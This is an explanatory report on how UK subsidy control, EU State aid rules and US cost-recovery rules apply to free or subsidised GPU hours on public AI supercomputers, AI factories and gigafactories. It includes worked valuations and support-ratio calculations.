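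UKRI exempts academic organisations from the support ratios. The exemption depends on the type of organisation, but whether the Act applies depends on the activity, so the university has to identify a case like this itself. On Isambard-AI, the ban on commercial use should prevent the work anyway.

The twelve-person start-up in Leeds that wants to detect cracks in turbine blades gets free GPU hours, while its competitors pay for theirs. The company's lack of a product is a weak argument that it is not on a market, because the hours are meant to help it enter one. The award is specific because capacity is limited. Choosing some winners by lottery does not change this, since they still gain an advantage over unsuccessful applicants.

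The last condition leaves the most room for doubt. A few thousand GPU hours may not change any market, but the Act requires only that the award could have an effect, and UKRI treats all AIRR awards as falling under the Act. The August 2025 edition of the UK government's statutory guidance, *UK subsidy control regime*, added advice that authorities document how they applied the four conditions, particularly in unclear cases.

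### What a GPU hour is worth

The value of a subsidy in kind is what the recipient saves compared with commercial terms. The UK government's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route Guidance* illustrates this with a one-year loan of £1 million at 4% when the commercial rate is 5%. The subsidy is the £10,000 of interest saved. For a free GPU hour, the saving is the whole commercial price. If UKRI charged £1 for an hour that costs £3 elsewhere, the subsidy would be £2.

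UKRI presumably gives applicants a price somewhere in the application process. A rough figure can be derived from public spending. According to UKRI, the government will have invested over £350 million in Isambard-AI and Zenith by 2030. Suppose that Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips run for five years and are busy 80% of the time:

5,448 × 8,760 hours a year × 5 × 0.8 ≈ 191 million GPU hours

£350 million ÷ 191 million ≈ £1.80 per GPU hour

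This is an estimate, not an official price. It includes money that went to Cambridge, which makes it too high. UKRI does not say whether the total includes electricity and staff, and leaving them out would lower the estimate.

The estimate is also based on cost, whereas the legal test is based on commercial price. Cloud companies add a profit margin and charge more for short contracts than for long ones. The second column of the table therefore uses an assumed commercial price of £3.

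| Largest award | GPU hours | At £1.80 | At £3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | £18,000 | £30,000 |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | £36,000 | £60,000 |
| Innovator | 150,000 | £270,000 | £450,000 |
| Sovereign AI | 1,000,000 | £1.8 million | £3 million |

A cautious authority would value the GPU hours at the ordinary rental price, because a competitor could argue that the company avoided an ordinary rental bill. The terms of use could justify a lower value. The University of Bristol provides Isambard-AI "as is", makes no backups, forbids commercial use and generally limits its liability to £1,000, and a paying customer would expect a discount for these terms.

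### Small awards: minimal financial assistance

A public authority can give an enterprise up to £315,000 as minimal financial assistance without assessing the award against the subsidy principles. The limit covers the current financial year and the two before it, so for an award in December 2026 the period starts on 1 April 2024. The authority states the value in writing and asks the enterprise to confirm that the award will not take it over the limit.

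The £315,000 is a single allowance for the whole enterprise, including companies under common control, whatever the money is for. If the Leeds company had already received £290,000 of this assistance from its council to fit out a workshop, it would have £25,000 left. A full Gateway award would be within that amount at £1.80 per GPU hour but not at £3.

Most companies could take a Gateway award this way without submitting a project budget. UKRI instead applies support ratios, which require more paperwork but let a company keep its allowance for other purposes.

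### The streamlined route for research, development and innovation

Streamlined routes are subsidy schemes that the government has already assessed. Any British public authority can use them without assessing its own award, as long as the award meets the conditions. The terms of the research route (reference SC10780) are in the *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Subsidy Scheme* (2023) from BEIS, the business department at the time.

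| Category | Cap per enterprise | Small firm | Medium firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | £3 million per project | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Industrial research | £3 million per project | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Experimental development | £3 million per project | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Innovation support for small and medium-sized firms | £500,000 | 50% | 50% | Not eligible |

The percentages are support ratios, and the lower of the cap and the ratio applies. UKRI uses the same support ratios for Gateway awards in the first three categories, though its page does not mention SC10780.

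Industrial research seeks new knowledge for developing or significantly improving products, while experimental development uses existing knowledge to do so. The Leeds company is probably doing industrial research if it invents a new method for finding cracks beneath the paint. If it adapts a published vision model to turbine photographs, it is probably doing experimental development, and its support ratio is 25 percentage points lower. Much AI work in start-ups is experimental development, but the higher ratio gives applicants a reason to describe it as industrial research.

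The route also has conditions that have nothing to do with the size of the award:

- The company does the work in the UK and intends to exploit the results in or from the UK.
- The authority publishes objective selection criteria in advance.
- The eligible costs arise directly from the project, and the project needs them.
- The project has not started. There are exceptions if the subsidy will widen or speed up the project, or if the authority has agreed in writing to an early start because the project would not otherwise be viable.

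The last condition can be a problem for AI companies, which often start training on rented GPUs while they wait for a decision. The Leeds company could not finish half its training run and then ask for free hours to avoid paying for the rest, but it could ask for hours to train a larger model than it had planned.

**Firm size.** A firm is small if it meets at least two of three limits: turnover of up to £10.2 million, a balance sheet total of up to £5.1 million, and up to 50 employees. For a medium-sized firm the limits are £36 million, £18 million and 250 employees. These come from the Companies Act as it stood in January 2023. Ministers raised the financial limits in April 2025, but SC10780 still uses the old ones. A company with 60 staff, a turnover of £12 million and a balance sheet total of £4 million is therefore small in company law but medium-sized under SC10780.

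UKRI sends Gateway applicants to the general guidance on company accounts, where they may find the newer size limits and claim 70% when they are entitled to 60%. Companies under common control count as one enterprise, so a ten-person spin-out controlled by a multinational is a large firm.

SC10780 runs until 4 January 2029, but its caps may change sooner. The law firm TLT's *UK Subsidy Control*, written in September 2026, reports that the government is revising the route and is expected to publish a new version in the autumn. Applicants should check which version applies on the day of their award.

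### A scheme assessed against the principles

An authority can also design its own subsidy or scheme. It then has to conclude that the subsidy is consistent with the Act's seven principles. Applied to a compute scheme for start-ups, they raise these questions:

- Does the scheme pursue a specific public objective, such as correcting a shortage of GPUs that the market has failed to fix?
- Are the awards no larger than necessary?
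- Will the hours change what the start-up does?
- Would the start-up have paid for the computing anyway?
- Could a less distorting measure, such as a loan or discounted hours, do the same job?
- Does the design limit harm to competition and investment within the UK?
- Do the benefits outweigh the harm, including harm to international trade?

The UK government's *Subsidy control principles assessment case study* (2026) tells authorities to match the depth of the analysis to the subsidy's size and likely effect on competition. The hardest question here is probably what the start-up would have paid for anyway. A well-funded start-up that needs a model will usually rent GPUs if it gets none free, so the subsidy increases its profits without producing more research.

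Public authorities must also refer very large subsidies to the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The threshold outside sensitive sectors, such as steel and cars, rose from £10 million to £25 million in 2025. Ashurst's *Consultation outcome* explains that an award of over £1 million also needs referral if it takes total related subsidies over the threshold within three financial years. At £3 per GPU hour, £25 million is 8.3 million hours, over eight times the largest Sovereign AI award.

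According to UK government guidance for recipients, the unit reports within 30 working days of accepting a referral, and the authority must then consider the report for at least five working days. The authority can grant the subsidy whatever the report concludes. The EU, by contrast, generally prohibits aid that the Commission has not approved or exempted, according to the law firm CMS.

### How the support ratios work

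The free compute counts as part of the project's costs, and the company pays for the remainder. The calculation is:

total eligible costs = value of the compute ÷ support ratio

company's own share = total eligible costs − value of the compute

| | Feasibility study or industrial research | Company's share per £1 of compute | Experimental development | Company's share per £1 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
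| Small | 70% | £0.43 | 45% | £1.22 |
| Medium | 60% | £0.67 | 35% | £1.86 |
| Large | 50% | £1.00 | 25% | £3.00 |

The ratios are easy to meet for a Gateway award. If the Leeds company uses 10,000 GPU hours worth £18,000 for experimental development, it needs total costs of £40,000 and must fund £22,000 of that itself. Three months' pay for two engineers would exceed that share. With the 50% top-up, the compute is worth £27,000 and the company's share rises to £33,000.

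An award of one million free GPU hours is harder for a small firm to match. At £1.80 an hour, the firm would have to fund about £770,000 for industrial research or £2.2 million for experimental development. At £3 an hour, these amounts rise to £1.3 million and £3.7 million, and the award reaches the £3 million cap. At any higher price, an authority could not give a million free hours under SC10780.

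BEIS allows a further 15 percentage points for effective collaboration, either between enterprises, at least one of which is small or medium-sized, or with a university or other research organisation that is free to publish its own results. The partners must define the project together and share its risks and results, so a company that only pays a university for research does not qualify. With its university partner, the Leeds company might reach 60% for experimental development. UKRI does not offer this uplift on its Gateway page.

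### The July 2026 cloud call

In a one-week call in July 2026, the UK government offered small and medium-sized companies credits for commercial clouds instead of time on a public supercomputer. It aimed to select about 20 projects and give each up to £400,000, or about £8 million in all (*Cloud access call*, 2026). Because the credits are in pounds, nobody has to estimate the value of a GPU hour.

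The government said it intended to use SC10780 but did not state a support ratio. For a small firm that takes the full £400,000, the scheme's ratios give:

- Industrial research: £400,000 ÷ 0.70 ≈ £571,000 in total, of which the firm funds about £171,000.
- Experimental development: £400,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ £889,000 in total, of which the firm funds about £489,000.

A medium-sized firm would have to fund about £267,000 or £743,000. A firm with a smaller budget can receive fewer credits. For example, a small firm whose experimental project costs £300,000 in total can take only £135,000 of credits.

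The government could also have used the category of innovation support for smaller firms, which includes cloud services. But only the costs of the services are eligible, so a firm that took £400,000 of credits would have to buy another £400,000 of such services itself. Under industrial research or experimental development, the firm can instead count its engineers' salaries as its share of the costs.

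The Hartree Centre, which hands out the credits, also provides research software engineers free to projects that need them. Their work is assistance in kind, just like free computing. A small firm with a £571,000 research project and £400,000 of credits is already at the 70% limit, so any free engineering would take it over unless its own costs also rose.

### Adding up earlier subsidies

An authority must count earlier subsidies from any public body, under any route, if they went to the same enterprise for the same project and substantially the same purpose within the current financial year and the two before it. If a project lasts longer than three years, the limits apply to its whole life.

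Under BEIS's scheme, earlier subsidies count towards both the £3 million cap and the support ratio. However, the UK government guidance on the scheme says that cumulation "does not involve subsidy ratios, only award amounts".

Suppose a small firm has an industrial research project costing £600,000, so its limit at 70% is £420,000. It already has a £300,000 public grant for the project. Under the scheme, it can take the remaining £120,000 in compute. If the authority instead applied the 70% limit to each subsidy separately, the firm could take £420,000 in compute and would receive £720,000 of public support for a £600,000 project. The government cannot have intended that. The scheme is the legal instrument and the guidance only explains it, so authorities should follow the scheme.

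Splitting one project into several to get round the limits is also forbidden. UKRI lets an organisation submit any number of Gateway applications but requires each one to be standalone. Three applications to train the same model in three stages would break both rules.

### Publication and recovery

An authority that gives a subsidy worth more than £100,000 has to enter it in a public database. For SC10780, the deadline is three months after the authority commits to the subsidy. Gateway and Rapid Access awards are well below the £100,000 threshold. The valuation matters most for an Innovator award of 50,000 GPU hours, which is worth £90,000 at £1.80 an hour and £150,000 at £3. The price the authority chooses would therefore determine whether it has to enter the award in the database, where the company's competitors could see it.

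In its 2026 review of the Act, the CMA reported complaints that entries were incomplete, duplicated or out of date. Slater, Wood and Vadher report in *Subsidy Control, 3.5 years on* that the government kept the £100,000 threshold and decided not to make authorities publish decisions that an award is not a subsidy. An engineering consultancy therefore cannot look up whether anyone considered the subsidy question before a university used free GPU hours for contract research.

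A recipient can lose a subsidy mainly through misuse or a successful challenge to the decision to give it. BEIS advises authorities to include a condition in each award that lets them recover any part of the subsidy used for another purpose. If the Leeds company used a quarter of its hours to run a paid inspection service, UKRI could ask for the value of that quarter. The company can't return used GPU hours, so it would have to repay in cash what it received as compute.

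An interested party, such as a competitor, can challenge a subsidy in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, generally within one month of publication. The Tribunal can order recovery. The 2023 edition of the UK government's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route Guidance* explains that the Tribunal cannot review awards that meet a streamlined route's conditions, only the route itself. An award that breaks a condition, for instance because the authority got the firm's size wrong, loses that protection, and the authority will usually have given a subsidy without assessing it against the principles.

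The risk from competitors looks small so far. According to TLT, four cases reached the Tribunal in 2025, and the Tribunal has found that the authority acted rationally in every subsidy case it has heard. Some lawyers see the small number of cases as a sign that private enforcement does not work, while the CMA thinks it is too early to judge.

### Can a start-up sell what it builds on Isambard-AI?

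The University of Bristol's ban on commercial use and requirement to publish all results are hard to reconcile with awards to companies developing products. As of April 2026, users also had to promise that their research "will not be undertaken for private or commercial consumption or gain".

The restrictions come from the grant that paid for the machine. The grant terms, which the University of Bristol reproduces, list the intended uses as AI safety research and computing for universities, non-profit research organisations and public bodies. The terms mention the Frontier Model Taskforce, which the government renamed in November 2023, so they predate the routes for businesses. The government most likely changed its mind about who should use the machine and left the old terms in place.

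The largest offer to companies comes from Sovereign AI, a government fund that invests in British AI start-ups. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* describes awards of up to 1 million GPU hours per start-up on machines including Isambard-AI, in a round that has since closed. The fund chose companies partly on how they planned to grow (their "scaling pathway"). *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (Sovereign AI, 2026) reports that the fund received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours in total. That is about 17 months of Isambard-AI's entire capacity.

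Sovereign AI does not explain on these pages which subsidy route it uses or how its offer fits with Bristol's ban. There are several ways to reconcile them, none entirely satisfactory:

- **Narrow meaning.** "Commercial use" could mean running a service for customers, so that developing a prototype is allowed. This fits UKRI's decision to accept experimental development, and the grant terms leave intellectual property with whoever creates it. It does not fit the promise about private gain, since a start-up normally develops a prototype to make money.
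- **Written exception.** Bristol's terms allow exceptions "agreed in writing", but the phrase applies to the rule that projects must hold a UKRI award. It could let in a project chosen by Sovereign AI without lifting the commercial ban.
- **Separate agreement.** Bristol could agree different terms with a start-up. It would need UKRI's consent, because the grant terms also bind Bristol itself. This is the safest solution for the company.

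Subsidy law does not require either restriction. SC10780 does not oblige a company to publish its results, and it bans commercial use only for equipment bought under the category for smaller firms. The route requires the company to intend to exploit its results. BEIS defines exploitation as making use of economic or social benefits, and says it "includes commercialisation". A company could satisfy both documents by releasing its model for free, because that brings a social benefit. But a company whose product is the model would have to promise Bristol not to seek commercial gain while telling the funder how it will exploit the model.

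A company that publishes its results freely gains less of an advantage over its competitors, because they can use the results too. The award is still a subsidy, because the company saves the cost of the computing.

Before it starts training, the Leeds company should ask both UKRI and Bristol to confirm in writing whether it may sell a service based on the trained model, whether "all results" includes the weights, and whether it may delay publication to file a patent. A company that gets cloud credits avoids Bristol's terms but still has to use the credits for the research it described.

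### Northern Ireland and the Windsor Framework

EU State aid rules still apply to some UK subsidies. Article 10 of the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit arrangement for Northern Ireland formerly called the Northern Ireland Protocol, applies them to subsidies that affect trade in goods or electricity between Northern Ireland and the EU, but not trade in services.

The company's product matters more than the computer's location in deciding whether UK or EU subsidy law applies. A Belfast company that uses free GPU hours on Isambard-AI to develop a subscription translation service stays under UK law. A Belfast manufacturer that uses them to design a heat pump for sale in Dublin probably comes under EU law. A product that combines the two, such as a medical scanner with a diagnostic model inside, is harder to classify, but it should be treated cautiously because the scanner is a good.

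Companies elsewhere in the UK are affected only in limited circumstances. In a 2023 joint declaration, the UK and the EU said that a subsidy must have a genuine and direct link to Northern Ireland and a real, foreseeable impact on its trade with the EU. The size of the company and of the subsidy both matter, as does the company's share of the Northern Irish market. If the Leeds company sold a few inspection drones in Belfast, an £18,000 Gateway award would almost certainly not meet this test. A large manufacturer in England that supplied much of the Northern Irish market would need to check whether its award did.

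If Article 10 applies, the authority cannot use SC10780, and the award needs a basis in EU law. UKRI asks Gateway applicants whether subsidy or State aid rules apply to their organisation. It also warns that State aid awards use the European Commission's 2003 definition of firm sizes, so a Belfast manufacturer could count as small under one regime and medium-sized under the other.

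## State aid in the European Union and cost recovery in the United States

EU law prohibits state aid that the European Commission has neither approved nor exempted. A company that gets free GPU hours from a national centre inside the EU therefore needs a basis in EU law for them, as does a Belfast manufacturer that falls under Article 10 of the Windsor Framework. The United States has no general law of this kind. Its public laboratories mostly ask whether users will publish their results, and charge those who will not.

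### The Article 107 test

Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a measure as State aid if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The benefit comes from State resources, and the decision to give it is attributable to the State. Lawyers call the second part imputability.
2. It gives an undertaking (the EU term for an enterprise) an advantage that it would not have had on the market.
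3. It favours some undertakings over others.
4. It distorts competition, or threatens to, and affects trade between member states.

This resembles the British test, but mistakes are more expensive. Under Article 108(3), a government must notify the Commission of planned aid and wait for its decision. If the government gives aid without approval or an exemption, the Commission has up to ten years to order it to recover the value with interest. A start-up could therefore have to repay the value of GPU hours long after it retired the model it trained with them.

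The operator of a public compute system may receive aid when a government pays for the machine, and a company may receive aid when it gets time on the machine below the market price.

| | Aid to the operator | Aid to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Money to build and run the machine | Free or cheap GPU hours |
| No aid if | The machine serves non-economic research, with little economic use; or the State buys a service at a market price | The company pays a market price; or the EU itself awards the hours |
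| Usual exemption | Research-infrastructure aid | Small-aid limit, project aid or innovation aid |

State aid must be assessed separately for the operator of a computing centre and for its users. A national centre used almost entirely by academics may receive no aid itself but still give aid to the one start-up it hosts for free. If an operator passes the whole benefit on to its users, the Commission can treat it as an intermediary, and only the users receive aid.

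### The 20% allowance

The Commission's 2022 framework for research, development and innovation aid separates a research organisation's economic activities from its non-economic ones. Teaching, independent research and open dissemination of results are non-economic, while contract research and renting equipment to companies are economic. Public money for non-economic work is not State aid, provided the organisation keeps separate accounts for the two kinds of activity so that one doesn't subsidise the other.

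The operator's funding can fall entirely outside the State aid rules if economic use of the facility is small and "ancillary", meaning necessary for running the facility or closely linked to its main research use. The Commission accepts that economic work is ancillary if it uses exactly the same inputs as the rest of the work, such as equipment and staff, and takes up no more than 20% of the entity's annual capacity.

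Take a machine the size of Finland's Roihu, with 528 GPUs:

528 × 8,760 hours = 4,625,280 GPU hours a year

20% of 4,625,280 = 925,056 GPU hours

If companies use 600,000 hours, their share is 13% and the funding stays outside the state aid rules. If they use one million, their share is 21.6%, which is above the 20% threshold. The operator then needs an exemption or approval for all of the aid in that share, not just the part above 20%. If public bodies paid €50 million for the machine, the share linked to economic use is about €10.8 million.

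The denominator is capacity, so idle hours still count in the operator's favour. A partition bought especially for companies probably fails the test at any size, because its work would not use the same inputs as the research. The framework has no express rule for counting hours that companies receive free. A cautious operator would count them as economic use, since providing computing to companies is an economic activity whether the company or a ministry pays.

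### Money that the EU manages itself

State aid rules can apply to EU money. The Commission's 2016 notice on the notion of State aid treats EU funds as State resources if national authorities have discretion over how to use them, as they do with regional development funds. Money that the EU awards directly, with no national discretion, is not a State resource.

The General Block Exemption Regulation, which exempts common kinds of aid from notification, applies the same distinction when authorities add up public support. If a project combines national aid with funding managed centrally by EU institutions, agencies or joint undertakings, only the national aid counts towards the aid limits. Total public funding still may not exceed the most generous rate that EU law allows for the costs being funded.

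The EuroHPC JU is a joint undertaking of this kind, so free hours that it awards a company from the EU's share of a machine are normally not State aid. The same number of hours would probably be State aid if the Finnish government gave them to that company from the national share of the same machine.

### Exemptions for national awards

A national operator can choose among several exemptions. Unless otherwise noted, they come from the block exemption regulation, and the thresholds are those in force in December 2026. The percentages are support ratios, which work as they do in the British scheme and are largely the same for research projects.

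| Basis | Who gets it | Largest aid | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-aid limit (separate regulation) | Any company | €300,000 over three years per member state | None |
| Research infrastructure | Operator | €35 million per infrastructure | 50%, or 60% in some joint or EU-selected projects |
| Industrial research | Company | €35 million per project | 70% small, 60% medium, 50% large |
| Experimental development | Company | €25 million per project | 45% small, 35% medium, 25% large |
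| Innovation aid | Small and medium-sized firms | €10 million per project | 50%; up to 100% for support services worth at most €220,000 over three years |

Small amounts of aid, known as *de minimis* aid, are the simplest route because the award needs no project budget. The limit is €300,000, which covers 100,000 GPU hours at an assumed market price of €3 per hour. It applies to the whole corporate group, but separately in each member state, so a company could receive €300,000 from Finland and another €300,000 from Sweden.

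In the example above, the operator could receive research-infrastructure aid for half of the €10.8 million linked to economic use, or €5.4 million, and would have to cover the rest from other sources, such as fees. It must open the machine to several users on transparent and non-discriminatory terms and charge economic users a market price, or cost plus a reasonable margin if no market price exists. A company that has paid at least 10% of the investment may get preferential terms in proportion to its contribution. The government must monitor economic use and recover aid if that use exceeds what it assumed.

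The pricing condition makes it harder for a centre to help start-ups. A centre that gives companies free hours does not meet the condition unless another public body pays the market price on their behalf. That payment is then aid to the company and needs its own exemption.

Project aid can take the form of free compute hours that cover part of a research project's costs, as under UKRI's Gateway route. A small firm doing experimental development with 200,000 hours worth €600,000 would need a project costing €1.33 million and would fund €733,000 of it itself. Collaboration with another firm or a research organisation can raise the share of costs that aid may cover by 15 percentage points, and so can wide publication of the results. A company must apply before it starts work.

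Innovation aid lets a government pay the full price of innovation support services for a smaller firm, up to €220,000, or about 73,000 GPU hours at €3 each. These services are defined to include cloud and data storage and services from research infrastructures, so computing time should qualify if the firm uses it to develop a better product or process. When the government pays the full price, the firm needs no matching budget, so innovation aid is more useful to a five-person start-up than project aid.

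Aid that no exemption covers needs the Commission's approval. A single company could receive one million compute hours, worth €3 million, as project aid without notification, but only if it could show enough project costs.

### Has the Commission adopted the new block exemption?

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have adopted a replacement for the General Block Exemption Regulation, which expires on 31 December. According to the Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*, an eight-week public consultation began on 25 February, with adoption planned for the end of the year and entry into force on 1 January 2027. Officials presented a revised draft to member states on 1 September, according to the Commission's *Commission expert groups in State aid*.

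The text was still a draft on 28 October, when the Guild, an association of research universities, published its comments. Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 27 November that the Commission expected the new regulation to enter into force in "early 2027", a less specific date than 1 January.

A short delay would not stop existing programmes. The current regulation keeps aid schemes exempt for six months after it expires, which would cover a national scheme of free GPU hours until the end of June 2027. The extension applies to schemes, so a ministry making a one-off award to a single company in January would be in a weaker position. It could instead use the small-aid limit, which is set by a separate regulation that runs until the end of 2030.

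Three changes in the drafts could matter for public compute:

- **Start-ups with losses.** The current regulation excludes most "undertakings in difficulty", which include a company that has lost more than half of its share capital. Suppose a four-year-old AI start-up has raised €2 million and lost €1.2 million of it. It is excluded even if its investors are satisfied, because losses of this size are normal while it builds a product. Small firms less than three years old escape the rule. The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026) supports the draft's separate category of innovative enterprises, and measures to let such firms keep receiving research support through early financial trouble.
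- **Applied research.** Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, an analysis of the first draft, reports a new category with this name. AI projects often fall on the border between industrial research and experimental development. Whether the new category removes that border depends on the final definition and rates.
- **Recovery from infrastructure.** According to Lexxion, governments would no longer have to claw back excess infrastructure aid after ten years. This would help less with GPUs than with buildings, because operators usually write off computing equipment over about five years. It could matter for the power supply and cooling that outlast several generations of chips.

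The Guild also wants university spin-offs to have access to research and testing infrastructures, and asks for guidance on how universities can support them. Under the current rules, a spin-off that wants to keep using its old laboratory's cluster gets no special treatment and counts as an ordinary company once it sells something.

The European Commission adopted a charter on 28 July 2026 to make it faster and easier for companies to use research facilities, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Daily News* (2026). The charter is guidance, so it cannot exempt a free or discounted service from the State aid rules.

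### EuroHPC's shares and prices

Under the 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC, the EU's share of time on each large machine is proportional to its financial contribution, up to half for the largest systems. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) allocates that share through its calls, and the host country or consortium allocates the rest. The JU also owns the largest machines it has bought, which limits the advantage that a host such as CSC gets from them.

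Under the regulation, academic and public-sector users get free computing time from the EU's share. Time can also be free for companies doing research funded by certain EU programmes, and for small and medium-sized firms' own innovation projects. The AI factories give free hours to small companies and start-ups on that last basis. Other commercial users pay a market-based price, set by the Governing Board, for the time they use.

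As adopted in 2021, the regulation also capped paid commercial use at 20% of the EU's share of each machine. The State aid allowance is a separate limit, measured against the machine's total capacity. If the EU owns half the time, the cap on paid use equals 10% of the machine. Free hours for small firms do not count towards that cap, but an operator may have to count them as economic use under the State aid allowance. An AI factory that gave 30% of a machine's time to start-ups for free could therefore be well within the cap on paid use but over the State aid allowance.

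A start-up may also have two accounts on the same AI factory with different legal consequences. Hours won in a EuroHPC call normally do not count towards its small-aid limit, while hours from a national programme can. The national operator has to ask about earlier aid and tell the company in writing what the new award is worth, so it helps founders to keep the two award letters separate.

### The gigafactories: public money as a purchase

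Council Regulation 2026/150, adopted on 16 January 2026, amended the EuroHPC regulation to add AI gigafactories. Private consortia will build and own these, so the JU cannot rely on ownership as it does with supercomputers. Instead, the EU and national governments will jointly buy computing time from the consortia.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), dated 28 July, seeks seven projects in two lots and measures size in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

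| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money per project in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Only phase 1 has firm funding, with €1 billion in total from the EU. Phase 2 depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Participating states must at least match the EU's money, and several states can share the cost. In the call's example, one state pays €120 million and another €80 million towards a Lot 2 project.

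In each phase, the EU's contribution may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. The following amounts of spending would be needed to receive the full EU payments:

- Lot 1, phase 1: €100 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €588 million
- Lot 2, phase 1: €200 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €1.18 billion
- Lot 2, both phases: €1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

The last figure exceeds the call's minimum estimate of €4 to €5 billion for an entire gigafactory, buildings included. A project near the minimum would therefore get less than the advertised maximum. If states match the EU exactly, public buyers together could pay up to 34% of the equipment cost.

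The authorities pay over five years, starting when the first phase is ready, which must be within 18 months of signing. In Lot 1, half of the computing time they buy is on a managed platform for developing models, and half is for ready-made AI services, such as hosted models. The split in Lot 2 is 60% to 40%. The prices include software and support, so they are not directly comparable with the price of renting a bare GPU.

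A facility with 25,000 chips provides roughly 1.1 billion chip hours over five years. If the EU and a host state spend €200 million at an assumed €3 per chip hour, they get about 67 million hours, or 6% of the total, and the consortium can sell the rest.

### Do the gigafactories receive State aid?

The EU's half of the money is the easier part, because an EU body awards it directly. The national half comes from State resources, and EuroHPC has designed the procedure so that the choice of recipient is not attributable to any state. A note by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking that answers governments' questions, written before the call, explains how:

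- A state commits its money before the call opens, without knowing who will apply.
- If the JU selects a site in its territory, the state has to pay. If not, the commitment lapses.
- States have no role in evaluating or selecting the tenders.
- A state may not limit its commitment to consortia based in a single country, because that would give it some control over whom it finances.
- Governments may consult the market in general, but should not discuss the content of future bids with particular consortia.

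This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A state still decides whether to commit money and how much, knowing that it can go only to a site in its own territory. States also have seats on the Governing Board, which makes the award, even though the note excludes them from the evaluation. If only one consortium in a country is ready to bid, a competitor could argue that a ministry setting aside €100 million for a gigafactory there has in effect chosen the recipient.

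The second argument is that a purchase at a market price gives no advantage. The Commission generally presumes that a competitive, transparent and non-discriminatory tender leads to market terms. The July call is an open procedure, and bidders compete partly on unit prices that the JU adjusts for each chip's performance. The JU also expects the kind of volume discount a large private customer would get.

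Some features look less like an ordinary purchase. Customers don't normally limit their orders to a percentage of the supplier's equipment costs. The earlier note let bidders choose between an upfront payment towards equipment and a purchase of computing time, and described the two as financially equivalent once the cost of capital was included. The call describes only the purchase, but still presents it as a way to reduce the consortium's risk. The lower risk also benefits the part of the business that sells to large cloud companies.

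A Spanish provincial authority bought thousands of ferry vouchers from P&O, and the EU's General Court held in 2003 that a purchase at a market price can still be aid if the State did not actually need what it bought. The gigafactory buyers can show need more easily, since European researchers request more GPU hours than public machines can supply. A government that bought a fixed volume of hosted AI services and left much of it unused would find this harder to show.

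EU courts have not ruled on the gigafactory model. A state that wants more influence than the procedure allows, for example by giving extra money to a consortium of its choice, would need an exemption or the Commission's approval for that money.

The joint purchase addresses State aid to the consortium but not to the users of the compute. According to the EuroHPC note, each state will manage and allocate the capacity it receives. A ministry that gives its compute hours to a university for open research has no State aid problem. If it gives them free to a car maker, it has chosen the recipient and used State resources, so it needs one of the exemptions above. The JU's own awards from the EU's share should stay outside State aid rules, as they do at the AI factories.

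The call requires the operator to protect data from third countries' legal demands, such as export restrictions. But bidders will probably use mostly American chips, and the US remote-access rule requires suppliers to ask who a data centre's customers are. The gigafactory must also screen users across its whole capacity, including time resold by cloud companies, and get approval from a public governance body for sensitive agreements with non-EU entities. A bidder would therefore have to collect much of the information its American supplier wants while keeping operational data out of reach of American authorities.

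### The United States: free if you publish

The United States controls particular subsidies through the laws that create them, and foreign subsidies through trade law. No regulator checks whether a federal laboratory's free computing gives one American company an advantage over another. The main limits are conditions on the facilities.

The Department of Energy (DOE) runs some of the largest public supercomputers for open science. Its Office of Science defines a user facility by several conditions:

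- It is open to all interested users, regardless of nationality or institution.
- Reviewers allocate time according to the merit of the proposed work.
- Users pay nothing for non-proprietary work if they intend to publish the results in the open literature.
- Users pay the full cost of proprietary work.
- The facility does not compete with an available private-sector capability.

The first condition is about eligibility to apply. It doesn't override export control or a laboratory's security checks.

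In the United States, whether users pay depends on whether they publish their results, not on who they are. An aircraft manufacturer with 100,000 employees can get free computing time if reviewers approve its project and it publishes its findings. A three-person start-up that wants to keep its findings secret would have to pay $200,000 for 100,000 GPU hours, at an assumed full cost of $2 per hour. In the EU, the manufacturer's free hours from a national centre would be an advantage even if it published everything, though publication could raise its support ratio.

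The two kinds of user also sign different agreements. A company that pays in full can generally keep its data confidential and own its inventions. A non-proprietary user can usually own inventions too, but the government receives a licence to use them.

Full cost is also a different measure from market price. DOE's pricing regulation aims to recover what the service costs the government. If a laboratory can provide a GPU hour for $2 and cloud companies charge $3, a company that pays $2 has met the American rule, but the $1 difference could be an advantage under EU law.

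DOE also shares costs with industry through its High Performance Computing for Energy Innovation programme, which has paid national laboratories to work on manufacturers' problems. Companies, whether small or large, contributed at least 20% of the project's cost, often in staff time. Under the block exemption, a large European company doing experimental development would have to fund 75%.

Newer partnerships mix public and private use in one building. In October 2025, DOE announced machines at Oak Ridge for which AMD and its partners would provide equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. In the EU, such an arrangement would raise the question of whether the company paid a market price for the site and its electricity. In the United States, what the company pays for them depends on the terms of the agreement.

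The NAIRR pilot is open to universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies, and to start-ups and small businesses that have a federal grant. Its awards are for open research and education, and it has no general paid route for proprietary work. A start-up with only private investors therefore needs another option, such as DOE's paid access. NAIRR's new operations centre could change these terms as the NSF moves from a pilot to a permanent service.

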